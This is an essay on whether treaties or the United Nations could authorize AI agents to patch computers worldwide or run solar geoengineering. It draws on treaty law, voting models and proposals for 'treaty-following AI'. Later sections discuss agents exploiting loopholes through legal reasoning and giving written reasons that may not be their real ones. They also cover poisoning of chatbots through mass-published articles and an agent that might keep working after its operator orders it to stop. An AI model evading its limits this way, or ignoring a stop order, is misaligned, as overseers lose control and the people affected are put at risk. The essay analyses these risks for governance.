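# Could treaties or the United Nations authorize AI to act on global problems?

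## What would it mean for the world to authorize an AI to act?

States often give a job to someone who acts for many of them at once. They set up courts, send weapons inspectors and pay for vaccination campaigns, usually through a treaty or an organization that a treaty created, such as the United Nations. Until recently only people and institutions could do this work, but AI systems can now carry out long tasks on their own, so states could in principle give them some of these jobs. Globally beneficial AI action is anything an AI system does, beyond avoiding harm, to reduce a problem that affects many countries. Whether a treaty or a United Nations body could validly approve such an action depends a good deal on how far it reaches. Three imagined systems show the range.

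One is a methane detector that searches satellite images for plumes over oil fields, coal mines and landfills, locates each leak, and alerts the government of the country where it found the leak. Services of this kind already exist. Someone on the ground still has to fix the leak.

Another is a repair agent that scans the internet for computers with a known security hole, gets in through the hole and closes it. It does this in a hundred countries without asking the owners. Most owners would never notice, but a few would find that the repair had broken an old machine in a clinic or a waterworks.

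The last is a cooling programme. Aircraft release reflective particles high in the atmosphere to slightly reduce the sunlight reaching the ground, and an AI decides how much to release, where and when, adjusting as temperature and rainfall data come in. No country can opt out of this programme, because all countries share one atmosphere. By contrast, a government can ignore the detector's alerts, and the repair agent could skip a country that objected if it could tell accurately enough where a computer is.

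### What AI agents can do in late 2026

*Treaty-Following AI*, a legal paper on agents and international agreements, describes AI agents as systems that take instructions in ordinary language and then pursue difficult goals without detailed further guidance, using tools such as web search. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, grades them by how long the tasks they can complete take a human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published its newest measurements on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents inside the company that do well-defined research tasks worth a few days of a skilled researcher's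 time, while people still set the priorities.

The record is uneven, though. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of research tasks in the two-to-four-hour range without help, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models. They do worst on tasks where answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

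People can check whether a leak has been found or a security hole closed, so the jobs of the detector and the repair agent look suited to current agents. The cooling programme is harder. Software could plan flights and track temperatures, but somebody also has to decide how much drought risk to accept in one region for relief from heat in another, and there is no established correct answer to check that decision against.

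### Holding AI back and sending it out

Most proposals for AI treaties would restrict AI. The examples in *Treaty-Following AI* include limits on automated AI research that runs too fast to control, attacks on critical infrastructure, and help with coups. The paper also briefly discusses agreements aimed at "achieving significant good", but its example is a deal in which leading states share the gains from AI with others. Such a deal would determine who gets the money or technology without specifying what an AI may do.

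The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) noted that AI's possible benefits had drawn less attention in international governance than its dangers, perhaps because prominent initiatives included too few policymakers from the Global South. It sorted the proposed jobs of global AI bodies into four groups: pooling scientific knowledge, setting standards, spreading access to the benefits, and collective security. The four groups do not include commissioning an AI to work on a shared problem.

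Restraint is also easier to justify than action. When a state promises that its AI agents will stay out of foreign power grids, it limits only itself, so nobody abroad has to agree first. An agent that repairs foreign computers needs a right that its operator lacks, because the machines belong to other people and are subject to other governments' laws. Someone must also choose the problem, the method and who bears the risk. If a patch breaks the clinic's machine, or the cooling programme moves rain away from a farming region, people who had no part in the decision are harmed. Restraint can harm outsiders too, since a ban on some kind of AI research could delay a medicine and lead to deaths in countries that never signed. But those countries had no claim on the research, whereas they do have a claim to their own computers and, arguably, to their own weather.

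### Authorization and mandate

Authorization is permission, from a body with standing to give it, to do something the actor previously had no right to do. If the methane detector only reads images from orbit and sends messages, it probably doesn't need authorization. The repair agent clearly does, and the cooling programme needs it most.

Several things resemble authorization by the world but fall short of it. One is permission from a single government, which can allow a great deal on its own territory. Kenya could use its existing powers to pass a law letting the repair agent access computers in Kenya, but that law would not authorize the agent to act in Tanzania.

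A duty to act is different from authorization to act. A treaty can oblige its members to cut methane, and a member that neglects its leaks is then in breach, but that obligation doesn't give anyone the right to enter another country's gas field and close a valve. Nor does fully authorizing a cooling programme oblige anyone to fly it, since that would take a separate rule.

The methane detector gives advice, which can be better than any ministry could produce without changing who makes the decision. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), a paper on whether a superintelligent system could hold governing authority, discusses what the philosopher David Estlund calls the "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of thinking that superior knowledge by itself confers authority. The repair agent may know more about a hospital's network than the hospital does, but that knowledge alone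 doesn't authorize it to change the network.

Governments can approve of an act afterwards without having authorized it. Suppose the repair agent closes ten million security holes, breaks almost nothing, and ministers everywhere are pleased. They may waive any complaint, but the agent still had no right to enter the machines when it did. If the patch had wrecked the machines, the same unauthorized act would look like an attack.

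Joseph Raz's well-known "service conception", which the same paper discusses, does give results a role. It holds that an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do. A body with a long record of sound decisions about computer security might gain some legitimacy this way. But one lucky intervention wouldn't be enough, because the theory concerns a continuing relationship in which people do better by following the body than by deciding for themselves.

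An authorization's mandate sets out the task, the permitted means, the limits, the duration and who supervises. For the repair agent, the mandate would have to list which flaws it may fix and say whether it may read files as it enters a system. It would also need a rule for medical equipment, an end date and someone with the power to stop the agent. The cooling programme would need a temperature target, a maximum dose and a plan for winding down. The AI would have no right to act outside its mandate, so a vote that simply approved "using AI to cool the planet" would authorize either very little or far too much.

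### How states make a treaty

A treaty is the most direct way for states to write down such a mandate. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* follows the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title, so conventions, charters and protocols can all be treaties.

Suppose ninety states meet to write a treaty for the repair agent. Their diplomats negotiate a text, and the conference adopts it, which fixes the wording. Unless the states choose another rule, adoption takes two thirds of those present and voting, so sixty states could adopt a text that the other thirty dislike. Those thirty lose little at that point, because adoption does not bind any state to the treaty.

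Signature usually doesn't bind a state to the treaty either. Where a treaty calls for ratification, a state that signs shows that it intends to proceed toward ratifying, and it must in good faith avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The state formally consents to be bound when it ratifies, typically by depositing a document with the UN Secretary-General or another keeper of the treaty. The time between signature and ratification lets a government seek approval at home and pass any laws it needs. A state that took no part in the talks can join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. State consent here means a state's agreement to be bound, which its government usually gives through signature and ratification.

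The treaty enters into force once its own conditions are met, commonly a fixed number of ratifications, sometimes including some from certain kinds of state. Even then, it binds only its parties, the states that have accepted it. If forty of the ninety states ratify, the repair agent has a mandate from those forty, regardless of how many voted to adopt the treaty.

A state can also join with a reservation, a declaration that excludes or changes a provision for that state alone, if the treaty allows it and it is compatible with the treaty's purpose. This could work rather well for the repair agent, since a party might keep its military networks off limits. But a reservation that excluded one country's sky from the cooling programme would have no physical effect.

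Somebody then has to run the agreement. After the 1972 Stockholm conference on the environment, as Fitzmaurice (2023) recounts in a report for the Institut de droit international, states began to create regular gatherings of treaty members, to make the management of environmental agreements more efficient and flexible. Negotiators tend to call such a body a conference of the parties when it belongs to a convention and a meeting of the parties when it belongs to a protocol, according to the glossary of InforMEA, a UN-backed information service on environmental treaties. (A protocol of this kind is a more specific treaty that carries out the aims of a broader one. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is an example.)

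The best-known meeting of treaty parties is held under the UN's climate convention, the UNFCCC. All the parties meet, normally once a year, to review how the convention is working and make decisions to carry it out, as UNFCCC's *Conference of the Parties (COP)* explains. A cooling treaty could let a similar meeting change the dose limits without a new round of ratifications. But a body that meets once a year would need officials to watch the AI between meetings, because the AI would make decisions every hour.

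### The General Assembly and the Security Council

States could also take the matter to the United Nations, which already has a founding treaty, the Charter of 1945. The General Assembly is the only UN body in which all 193 member states sit, according to the United Nations' *Main Bodies*. Under the United Nations Charter, each member has one vote there, and important questions require a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. The Assembly can discuss nearly anything within the Charter's scope, but it can only make recommendations to states on those matters. It could urge every country to heed the methane detector, but a country could ignore that recommendation without breaking any rule.

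The Security Council is much smaller and much more powerful. It has fifteen members, five of them permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Decisions on anything beyond procedure need nine votes, and any permanent member can veto them by voting against. UN members have agreed to carry out the Council's decisions, and that it "acts on their behalf" when it exercises its responsibility for international peace and security. Few arrangements in existing law come closer to having one body act for the world. Whether insecure computers or a warming climate fall under peace and security is a separate question.

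The Charter also keeps the UN out of matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, except for enforcement under Chapter VII, which lets the Security Council bind all members and authorize force. An unpatched office computer in Lima looks like a domestic matter, at least until someone uses it to attack a hospital abroad.

### Legitimacy

Suppose a treaty on the cooling programme has validly entered into force with 150 parties. A farmer living under the particles could still ask what gave those governments the right to decide. That is a question about legitimacy. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two senses of the word. In the normative sense, an institution is legitimate if it has the right to rule, which includes making rules and getting people to comply by penalizing noncompliance or rewarding compliance. In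 the sociological sense, it is legitimate if people widely believe it has that right.

An institution may have the right to govern without the public believing that it does, and the public may also believe in a right that doesn't exist. Milder summers might make the cooling programme popular even if the body running it had no right to start, while a body with that right might lose the public's trust after one bad monsoon it did not cause. Buchanan and Keohane observe that when people disagree about whether the World Trade Organization is legitimate, they are normally disagreeing about the right itself, not about what others believe. They still argue that in a democratic era multilateral institutions thrive only if democratic publics see them as legitimate. A cooling programme would need that support more than most because it might have to run for decades.

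If an institution is legitimate, those under its rules have what Buchanan and Keohane call content-independent reasons to comply, or at least not to interfere. These reasons hold whatever one thinks of a particular rule. A government that considers this year's dose too high would still have a reason to leave the aircraft alone and argue for a lower dose at the next meeting. Legitimacy involves more than self-interest, since a country whose harvests improve has a motive to like the programme whether or not anyone had the right to launch it. But it doesn't require full justice. In Buchanan and Keohane's view, people disagree too much about what justice requires, and progress towards it needs working institutions in the meantime.

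They reject the idea that legal consent by states is enough to make an institution legitimate, partly because many of those states are undemocratic. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026), a paper on digital statecraft, is stricter. It requires consent from the people subject to an authority, who must also have the practical capacity to understand and shape the arrangement. Without that capacity there is only "the appearance of consent produced by the absence of alternatives". The repair agent could come closer to meeting this condition, because its designers could explain the patch and give each owner a way to decline it. People could not opt out of the cooling programme, so meeting the condition would depend on how much say they had before the aircraft took off.

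## Why is one government's approval not enough, and why not require everyone's?

If 150 governments backed a cooling programme, the farmer below would at least have somebody to argue with, but one country could run the programme by itself. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, estimates that offsetting this century's projected warming would cost about eight billion dollars a year, and thinks any determined country with a medium-sized economy could do it if nobody stopped it. The repair agent would probably be cheaper still. So a single government could approve something that every other country then has to live with. Requiring every country to agree first also fails, for much the same mathematical reason.

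### The most optimistic actor decides

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg imagine that any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet with sulfate particles. Each nation cares only about the common good and studies the question separately. Nineteen decide against it. The last one estimates that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, so the average temperature drops by almost a degree despite the nineteen refusals.

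When each of several well-meaning actors can act alone, the group acts too often, because the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about the idea. This problem is called the unilateralist's curse, and it occurs even when nobody is selfish or careless.

Suppose each of N actors has a probability p of mistaking a harmful action for a good one. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all of them avoid the mistake is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With 20 actors and a 5% error rate, 0.95^20 is about 0.36, so there is about a 64% chance that at least one of them takes the harmful action.

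The error rate depends on how bad the action is. In the fuller model of Bostrom and colleagues, the action has a true value, negative if it does harm, and each actor sees that value plus a random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, one actor alone goes wrong about 16% of the time. With four actors, the chance that at least one acts wrongly is roughly 50%, and with twenty it is 97%. Actors seldom carry out disastrous ideas, because hardly anyone misjudges them. The curse mainly affects moderately bad ideas, the kind that serious people disagree about.

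The same problem arises in auctions. The winner has often overpaid, since everyone else at the auction thought the item was worth less, as Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*. Sensible bidders therefore bid below their own estimate. A sensible government could likewise ask how far to trust its estimate if it turns out to be the highest in the world. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much caution this takes in a simple case. If only one actor can act, it should go ahead on any estimate above zero. With two actors, the estimate should exceed 0.54, and with four it should exceed 1, which is as large as the typical error. They doubt that people can make this adjustment reliably in practice, and a government whose harvests are failing seems especially unlikely to lower its own estimate.

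National law doesn't solve the problem either. Bostrom and colleagues observe that if every AI company obeys the law of its own country, the same problem arises among countries, and the one that likes the idea most is the most likely to allow it. A company that wanted to run the repair agent worldwide would need to find only one enthusiastic government.

Little or none of this applies to the methane detector, because a country that launches a poor one wastes its own money and sends some wrong alerts.

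### One mistaken refusal

If any member of a group can block a plan, the most pessimistic member decides. Bostrom and colleagues describe this as the reverse of the unilateralist's curse and illustrate it with a Norse myth. Hel, the goddess of the underworld, promises to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. Everything except one giantess does, so Baldr stays in the underworld. Their modern examples are treaties that take effect only when every signatory has ratified them, and the veto in the Security Council.

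Suppose all 193 UN members must agree to a good action, and each independently has a 2% chance of rejecting it by mistake. The chance that none of them does is 0.98^193, or about 2%, so the proposal would fail about 98% of the time. Even the five permanent members of the Security Council, with the same error rate, would wrongly veto about one good proposal in ten.

Repeating the vote doesn't help much. If the 193 states voted once a year, with a fresh chance of error each time, a good proposal would take about fifty years on average to pass. The real wait would probably be longer, because a ministry that misread the evidence last year will probably misread it again. Besides these honest mistakes, some governments would refuse in order to win concessions, which makes unanimity even harder.

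If every state had to approve, a harmful action could pass only if all 193 made the same mistake. For an action that might go catastrophically and permanently wrong, that protection may be worth years of delay. But requiring unanimity doesn't protect against failing to act when action is needed. If attackers are already using a security hole to shut down hospitals, leaving it open is also a choice that harms people.

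### What a two-thirds vote changes

Under a two-thirds rule, 129 of the 193 states must approve an action, so 65 refusals can block it. With a 2% error rate, about four states would wrongly refuse a good action, and the chance of reaching 65 is practically nil. A harmful action would need 129 states to support it by mistake, which is just as unlikely at a 5% error rate.

The rule also works when judgment is much worse than that. If each state wrongly rejected good actions a quarter of the time, fewer than 1% of good proposals would fail. If each did so 30% of the time, about 15% would fail, and at one third, about half would. A vote is robust because its result depends on opinions near the middle of the group, while under the other two rules the most or least favorable state decides. In the five-actor model of Bostrom and colleagues, a simple majority vote did nearly as well as actors who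 knew the true value.

Bostrom and colleagues first consider a vote among the actors who could carry out the action, since they are easy to identify, but they see two problems with limiting the vote to them. Two of three capable actors might favour a plan that nearly all of the millions affected oppose. The vote could also exclude actors who never developed the capability because they thought the idea was bad. Both problems seem worse for AI. A vote among the countries able to build a repair agent would leave out most of the countries whose computers the agent would enter.

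They also consider a nation that wants a vote but intends to act whatever the result. They see a case for excluding that nation from the vote because, unlike the other voters, it isn't giving up any freedom to act.

### When everyone asks the same adviser

All these figures come from multiplying probabilities, which is valid only if one state's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. That assumption is doubtful because governments read the same scientific assessments and may well consult the same few AI systems. In the extreme case, every state follows a single adviser that wrongly rejects 2% of good actions and wrongly endorses 5% of harmful ones.

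| Rule | Good action blocked, independent judgments | Harmful action taken, independent judgments | Good action blocked, one shared adviser | Harmful action taken, one shared adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of 20 states may act | about 0% | 64% | 2% | 5% |
| Two thirds of 193 must agree | about 0% | about 0% | 2% | 5% |
| All 193 must agree | 98% | about 0% | 2% | 5% |

If all 193 governments follow the same adviser, the voting rule stops mattering because they all vote the same way. The unilateralist's curse disappears and unanimity becomes workable, but a two-thirds vote no longer protects against error. The 64% and 98% figures are therefore close to worst cases, and the near-zero figures for the two-thirds rule are far too optimistic.

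An adviser can also decide a vote when only some states follow it. Under the two-thirds rule, 65 followers are enough to block a proposal and 129 are enough to pass it. Bostrom and colleagues similarly expect majority voting to reduce bias if the voters' biases are at least partly independent. A large majority for an AI mandate would therefore be little evidence that the mandate was a good idea if most delegations had consulted the same model, and even less if that model was closely related to the one that would receive the mandate. States could protect themselves by commissioning separate assessments, from different systems and from people, and by recording their judgments before they see anyone else's.

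### How large should the majority be?

In the discussion so far, states have disagreed because some of them were wrong, but they may also want different things. A country whose crops are wilting may want more cooling than a cold country does, and shared evidence will not change that. Weitzman built his voting model for this kind of disagreement.

Cutting emissions has a free-rider problem. Each country can enjoy the benefits and leave others to pay, so the world cuts too little. Putting particles in the stratosphere has the opposite problem, which Weitzman calls the free-driver problem. It is so cheap that the country wanting the highest dose can impose it on everyone, and every other country gets more than it wants. Weitzman assumes the others can't easily undo it.

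Weitzman's remedy is a vote in which the required majority depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose each unit of cooling beyond what a person wants does that person A units of harm, and each unit short of it does B units. If a share s of the world's people want a higher dose, raising it slightly prevents harm in proportion to B × s and causes harm in proportion to A × (1 − s). The increase is worthwhile only when s is larger than A / (A + B), so that fraction is the required majority. It is one half if both mistakes are equally bad, and two thirds if overdoing is twice as bad. Weitzman proposes, "somewhat arbitrarily", to treat overdoing as three times as bad, which gives three quarters. Lowering the dose would then take only one quarter of the votes.

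Suppose ten countries of equal population want cooling of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 degrees. With no rule, the country that wants the most cooling sets the level at 0.9. If unanimity is required, the country that wants none keeps it at zero. Under the three-quarters rule, a move from 0.1 to 0.2 passes with eight countries in favour, but a move to 0.3 gets only seven and fails. If each country loses three points for every tenth of a degree above the level it wants and one point for every tenth below, the total loss is 135 points at 0.9 degrees, 45 at zero and 37 at 0.2.

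Unanimity does rather well there, and far better than letting the most eager country decide. But if too little cooling is three times as bad as too much, the ranking flips. Zero cooling becomes the worst of these outcomes, at 135 points, and the best level is 0.7 degrees. The harm from requiring unanimity therefore depends on how harmful inaction is. By the same formula, requiring the consent of all 193 states, if they were equal in size, would make sense only if doing too much were more than 192 times as bad as doing too little.

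Weitzman acknowledges that his result depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that losses rise in a straight line and that everyone has the same ratio of costs, so a flooding delta and a mildly uncomfortable city lose equally from each missing unit. It also assumes that countries vote in proportion to population, which they don't do in the General Assembly. Ideally, countries would settle the ratio before any of them knows which side of it they will be on. Weitzman also admits that he has no good answer to why a country would accept such a vote.

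The model's principle that an action should be easier to scale back than to expand looks useful well beyond the weather. For the repair agent, adding a new type of flaw to its list might take three quarters of the votes, and removing one might take a quarter.

### Does the law already require a joint decision?

Even if a voting rule is good, states may have no duty to submit to a vote. Criddle and Fox-Decent (2019), in *Mandatory Multilateralism*, argue that states must work together on some subjects, contrary to the usual view that sovereign states may join multilateral arrangements or stay out as they please. They rely on two principles. The first is that states are legal equals, so none may dictate terms to another. The second is that states are joint stewards of certain things, such as the deep sea floor and endangered species, and must govern them collectively.

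The International Court of Justice has required states to cooperate in particular disputes. In 1984, in a case between Canada and the United States, it held that neighbouring states can't draw a sea boundary alone and must reach agreement or go to a competent third party. In 2010 it found that Argentina and Uruguay had to coordinate their management of a shared river. Criddle and Fox-Decent (2026), in *Mandatory Cooperation Under International Law*, go further and argue that states must cooperate on matters of international concern even where no treaty requires it.

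Under an old moral principle, nobody should be the judge in their own case. A government that cools the planet on its own authority decides how much its neighbours' rain is worth compared with its own comfort, even though it has a stake in the answer. A state that blocks everyone else can also be judging its own case, and the index of Criddle and Fox-Decent's book lists the Security Council veto under this principle.

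A duty to negotiate in good faith and give due regard to others' rights governs how states decide. It doesn't give each of them a veto or guarantee an agreement. It also has limits in court. In 2018 the International Court of Justice rejected Bolivia's claim that Chile was obliged to negotiate over access to the Pacific, one of the three disputes that the 2019 article examines. Criddle and Fox-Decent also leave aside how far states comply. Still, a government planning a cooling programme would find it hard to argue that it had no duty to consult other states.

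### When waiting is the mistake

The best reply to these arguments is that people die while international bodies deliberate. NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999 without the Security Council's authorization, and defenders of the bombing made roughly this argument.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is far from clear the world would have been better off historically if everyone had deferred to the group. Much progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, builds its case around this concession.

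They offer three answers. Successful rebels may be easier to remember than failed ones, such as Thomas Austin, the grazier who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Older societies may also have been so deferential that they benefited from more independent action. And a vote that included people outside the government might have backed Ellsberg. The third answer is the most relevant to AI. A leaker who defies his colleagues may have the public's support, but an AI that changes other people's weather without asking can't claim their support until somebody consults them.

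The objection about delay is harder to answer, because acting at once sometimes saves more lives in expectation. Suppose an action has a 90% chance of saving 1,000 lives a month and a 10% chance of killing 20,000 people. A joint review would take three months and would always catch the bad case. Acting at once loses 2,000 lives in expectation, which is 10% of 20,000. Waiting loses 2,700, which is 90% of the 3,000 lives the action could have saved during the review. Even with this perfect review, waiting is better only if the bad outcome would kill more than 27,000 people. Real joint bodies also make mistakes, and a majority may approve something dreadful for the minority.

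But someone has to estimate the 10%. If each state makes its own estimate, the first to act will tend to be the one with the lowest estimate of the danger, which is the unilateralist's curse again. States can avoid some of this by debating the question before an emergency. They could agree, for example, that the repair agent may fix a certain kind of security hole once attackers are using it against hospitals, and the agent could then start within the hour. The cooling programme would take years to prepare, so its backers would have a much weaker excuse for skipping the vote.

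## What could a treaty empower an AI system to do?

States that wanted the repair agent ready before the next attack on hospitals would need to put its powers in writing, most obviously in a treaty. Strictly speaking, an AI system holds no rights under international law, so the parties would be giving powers to each other, or to an organization they set up, and whoever received the powers would use the AI to exercise them. What the AI may do therefore depends on what its operator may do, which in turn depends on what each state could do by itself.

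### From one state's permission to an organization's powers

Governments already enter insecure computers within their own borders. In April 2021 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI, with a court's permission, had removed hackers' back doors from hundreds of mail servers in the United States and was trying to notify the owners. The FBI did not patch the underlying security holes.

A state can usually let someone else do what it may do itself. The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for putting international law into written form, addressed this in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Under Article 20, a state that validly consents to another state's act can't later claim that the act wronged it, as long as the act stays within the limits of the consent. If Kenya agrees to let a Japanese AI agent close one listed security hole on computers in Kenya, Japan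 doesn't wrong Kenya when the agent closes it. Kenya's consent wouldn't cover the agent also copying a ministry's email.

A state can't permit everything, even on its own territory. The computers in a foreign embassy in Nairobi are on Kenyan soil, but the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations protects embassy premises and archives, so Kenya's permission would not cover them. A government might also ratify the repair treaty without changing its own statutes. It would then be obliged to its treaty partners to permit repairs that its criminal law still forbids.

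If forty states grant such permission in one treaty, it covers their forty territories on the same terms, but no others. The treaty creates no power that its members lacked, but it makes the permission mutual and harder to withdraw quickly. Similarly, the Schengen Convention of 1990 in some cases allows police officers chasing a suspect to follow him into a neighbouring member state without asking first.

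States have granted narrower powers over computers. Under Article 32 of the 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a party may read data stored in another party's territory without asking that party's government only if the data is public or if someone with lawful authority to disclose it agrees. The article gives no right to change anything on the machine, so a treaty authorizing the repair agent would go much further.

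The forty states could set up an organization to run a single agent instead of admitting one another's agents. Eurocontrol, a European air traffic organization, works this way. Its controllers in Maastricht direct high-altitude flights over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and north-west Germany because those four states gave it the job.

An organization has only the powers its members gave it, along with those it needs to do its job. The International Court of Justice applied this limit in 1996, when it declined to answer the World Health Organization's question of whether using nuclear weapons was lawful. The WHO could deal with the weapons' health effects, but their legality was outside its functions. By the same reasoning, an organization founded to patch computers couldn't use its access to look for tax evaders.

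International law has no general rule on whether the organization could leave decisions to software, but EU law offers a useful test. In the *Meroni* case of 1958, the European Court of Justice held that a European authority may delegate clearly defined executive powers if others can check their use against objective criteria, but may not delegate broad discretion. Closing a security hole on a list that the members approved looks like an executive task. Deciding whether to risk a clinic's old scanner for the safety of the whole network involves discretion, so under this test officials would have to make that decision or write a rule for it in advance. The cooling programme would involve far more such decisions.

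### What no treaty can authorize

Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm at the time states conclude it. A peremptory norm is a rule that the international community of states as a whole accepts as allowing no exceptions, so states cannot override it by treaty, however many of them agree. The International Law Commission's 2022 list of examples, which it describes as incomplete, includes the bans on aggression, genocide, crimes against humanity, slavery, torture, and racial discrimination and apartheid. It also includes the basic rules of humanitarian law in war and the right of peoples to self-determination.

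Repairing computers clearly doesn't conflict with any of these. But if the parties also gave the agent a military job, such as disabling a rival's power grid in an unprovoked attack, that could amount to aggression. If it did, the whole treaty would be void, including the harmless patching, because Article 44 of the Convention wouldn't let the parties remove only the military clause. Under Article 64, an existing treaty also ends if it conflicts with a peremptory norm that emerges later.

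Courts have hardly ever voided a treaty on these grounds, and the drafters would probably worry more about ordinary obligations. A party to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights owes people on its territory protection from arbitrary or unlawful interference with their privacy, and other governments can't waive that duty on those people's behalf. If the agent read patients' files while patching, the state could be in breach of the Covenant even though every party to the repair treaty had approved. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a member's Charter obligations also prevail over those under any other treaty.

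### Tying an agent to a text

In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi propose a way to keep an AI agent within limits that states have agreed on. The agent would obey its operator, normally a state, except where obeying would breach a designated "AI-guiding treaty". Such a treaty could look like any other, or it could be much longer, because software can search thousands of pages in moments. The parties could write separate rules for a single military base or undersea cable. For the repair agent, they could add an annex covering every common model of medical scanner.

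The treaty would legally bind only the states, not the agent. The agent would be designed to stay within the treaty's terms, much as current models follow rules that their developers write.

In Maas and Olasunkanmi's sketch, an AI agent writes out its legal reasoning before it accepts a goal or takes a step. It looks for treaty provisions that the step might breach and considers what they could plausibly mean. If the text is unclear, it may check other international law or the rulings of a body the parties have chosen. It then estimates how likely the step is to breach the treaty. If the risk is higher than the parties have agreed to accept, the agent refuses and may suggest another way. Otherwise it can go ahead.

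The parties need to set the accepted risk carefully when an agent acts on a large scale. If they accept a 0.1% chance of a breach per repair, and the agent makes ten million repairs at exactly that risk, they should expect about ten thousand breaches. The breaches could also happen all at once, because an agent that misreads a clause will misread it on every machine.

To interpret a clause, the agent would apply Articles 31 to 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. These rules are also customary law, so they bind states that never joined the Convention, such as the United States. The agent would start from the ordinary meaning of the words, read in good faith, in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. It must also consider later agreements between the parties, their practice in applying the treaty, and other relevant rules of international law that bind them.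 If the meaning is still obscure or the result absurd, it could consult the negotiating records.

A treaty might let an AI agent repair "computers in hospitals". If a hospital's vulnerable admissions server is in a rented office across the street, the ordinary meaning of those words doesn't cover it. But if the treaty's stated purpose is to keep hospitals running during attacks, and the wards can't admit anyone without the server, that purpose supports allowing the repair. If the parties have openly accepted such repairs for years, their practice may settle the question.

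AI systems can do some of this already. In an experiment that Maas and Olasunkanmi describe, lawyers anonymously entered AI-written briefs in the 2025 Jessup moot court, a well-known student competition in international law. The briefs earned average to superior scores, some nearly perfect, though the judges found their legal analysis weaker than their organization. More worryingly, the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that the models they tested could describe the correct method for identifying customary law but didn't follow it. The models relied on material such as nonprofits' reports instead of evidence of what states do.

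Better answers from today's stronger models wouldn't solve this problem on their own. If an agent's written reasons aren't its real ones, a government that reads the log after a bad repair may learn little about what went wrong. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that the parties could settle for testing an agent until they all accept its readings of the treaty, whether or not it reasons like a lawyer. That seems reasonable for a short list of security holes, where testers can try most of the likely cases, but it would be much harder for the weather.

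### Loopholes and vague words

An agent that is good at legal reasoning can also use that skill to avoid the treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi imagine one arguing that treaties bind states, and that the text doesn't apply to it because it is neither a state nor part of one. They would close this loophole by naming the registered models in the treaty. A state could avoid the treaty more simply. Their proposal mainly covers agents that states run, so a ministry might hire a contractor whose agent follows no treaty, unless the parties also promise to regulate private agents at home.

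Rules without a stated purpose can be evaded in another way. If the treaty only forbids the agent to read patient files, an agent that copies them for someone else to read has arguably complied. A clause saying that the ban exists to protect patients' privacy would make that argument much weaker.

Vague words are harder to fix, because states often choose them deliberately when they can't agree on more precise ones. If a treaty allows agents to cause only "minor disruption", one government's agent might allow a minute of downtime and another's an hour, and a competent lawyer could defend either. Maas and Olasunkanmi doubt that a state would deploy an agent that ignored the state's interests when choosing among defensible readings. They think treaty partners might tolerate small differences.

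That tolerance makes sense for a treaty of restraint, but a repair treaty gives each state's agent access to other people's machines. If Japan's agent interprets "minor disruption" broadly, a clinic in Nairobi loses an hour of service. This is a good reason to have one organization run a single agent under an official interpretation that a tribunal can correct. The Vienna Convention allows this, because Article 31(4) lets the parties give a term a special meaning.

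Someone might also tamper with the evidence the agent relies on. The Pravda network, a set of websites and social media accounts, has published as many as 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence language models. Later tests found that leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least a third of the time. A government could similarly publish invented reports of how states apply the repair treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest letting agents consult only authenticated records, which seems manageable for a single treaty.

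### Refusing is not the same as acting

Better drafting could deal with most of these problems. A more basic limitation for globally beneficial action is that a treaty-following agent mainly refuses to do things. Maas and Olasunkanmi define the agent by what it won't do, and their decision procedure begins only when there is a goal or a step to check, although they also write that treaties could "constrain" or even "compel" what agents do.

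Suppose the treaty obliges each party to patch, within 24 hours, any security flaw that attackers are using against hospitals, and one ministry leaves its agent switched off. The ministry is in breach, but the agent has not disobeyed an instruction, because it received none. Designers could build an agent that treats its own inactivity as a breach and starts work unprompted. But such an agent might keep patching after its operator told it to stop, and whether states could control it is a separate problem.

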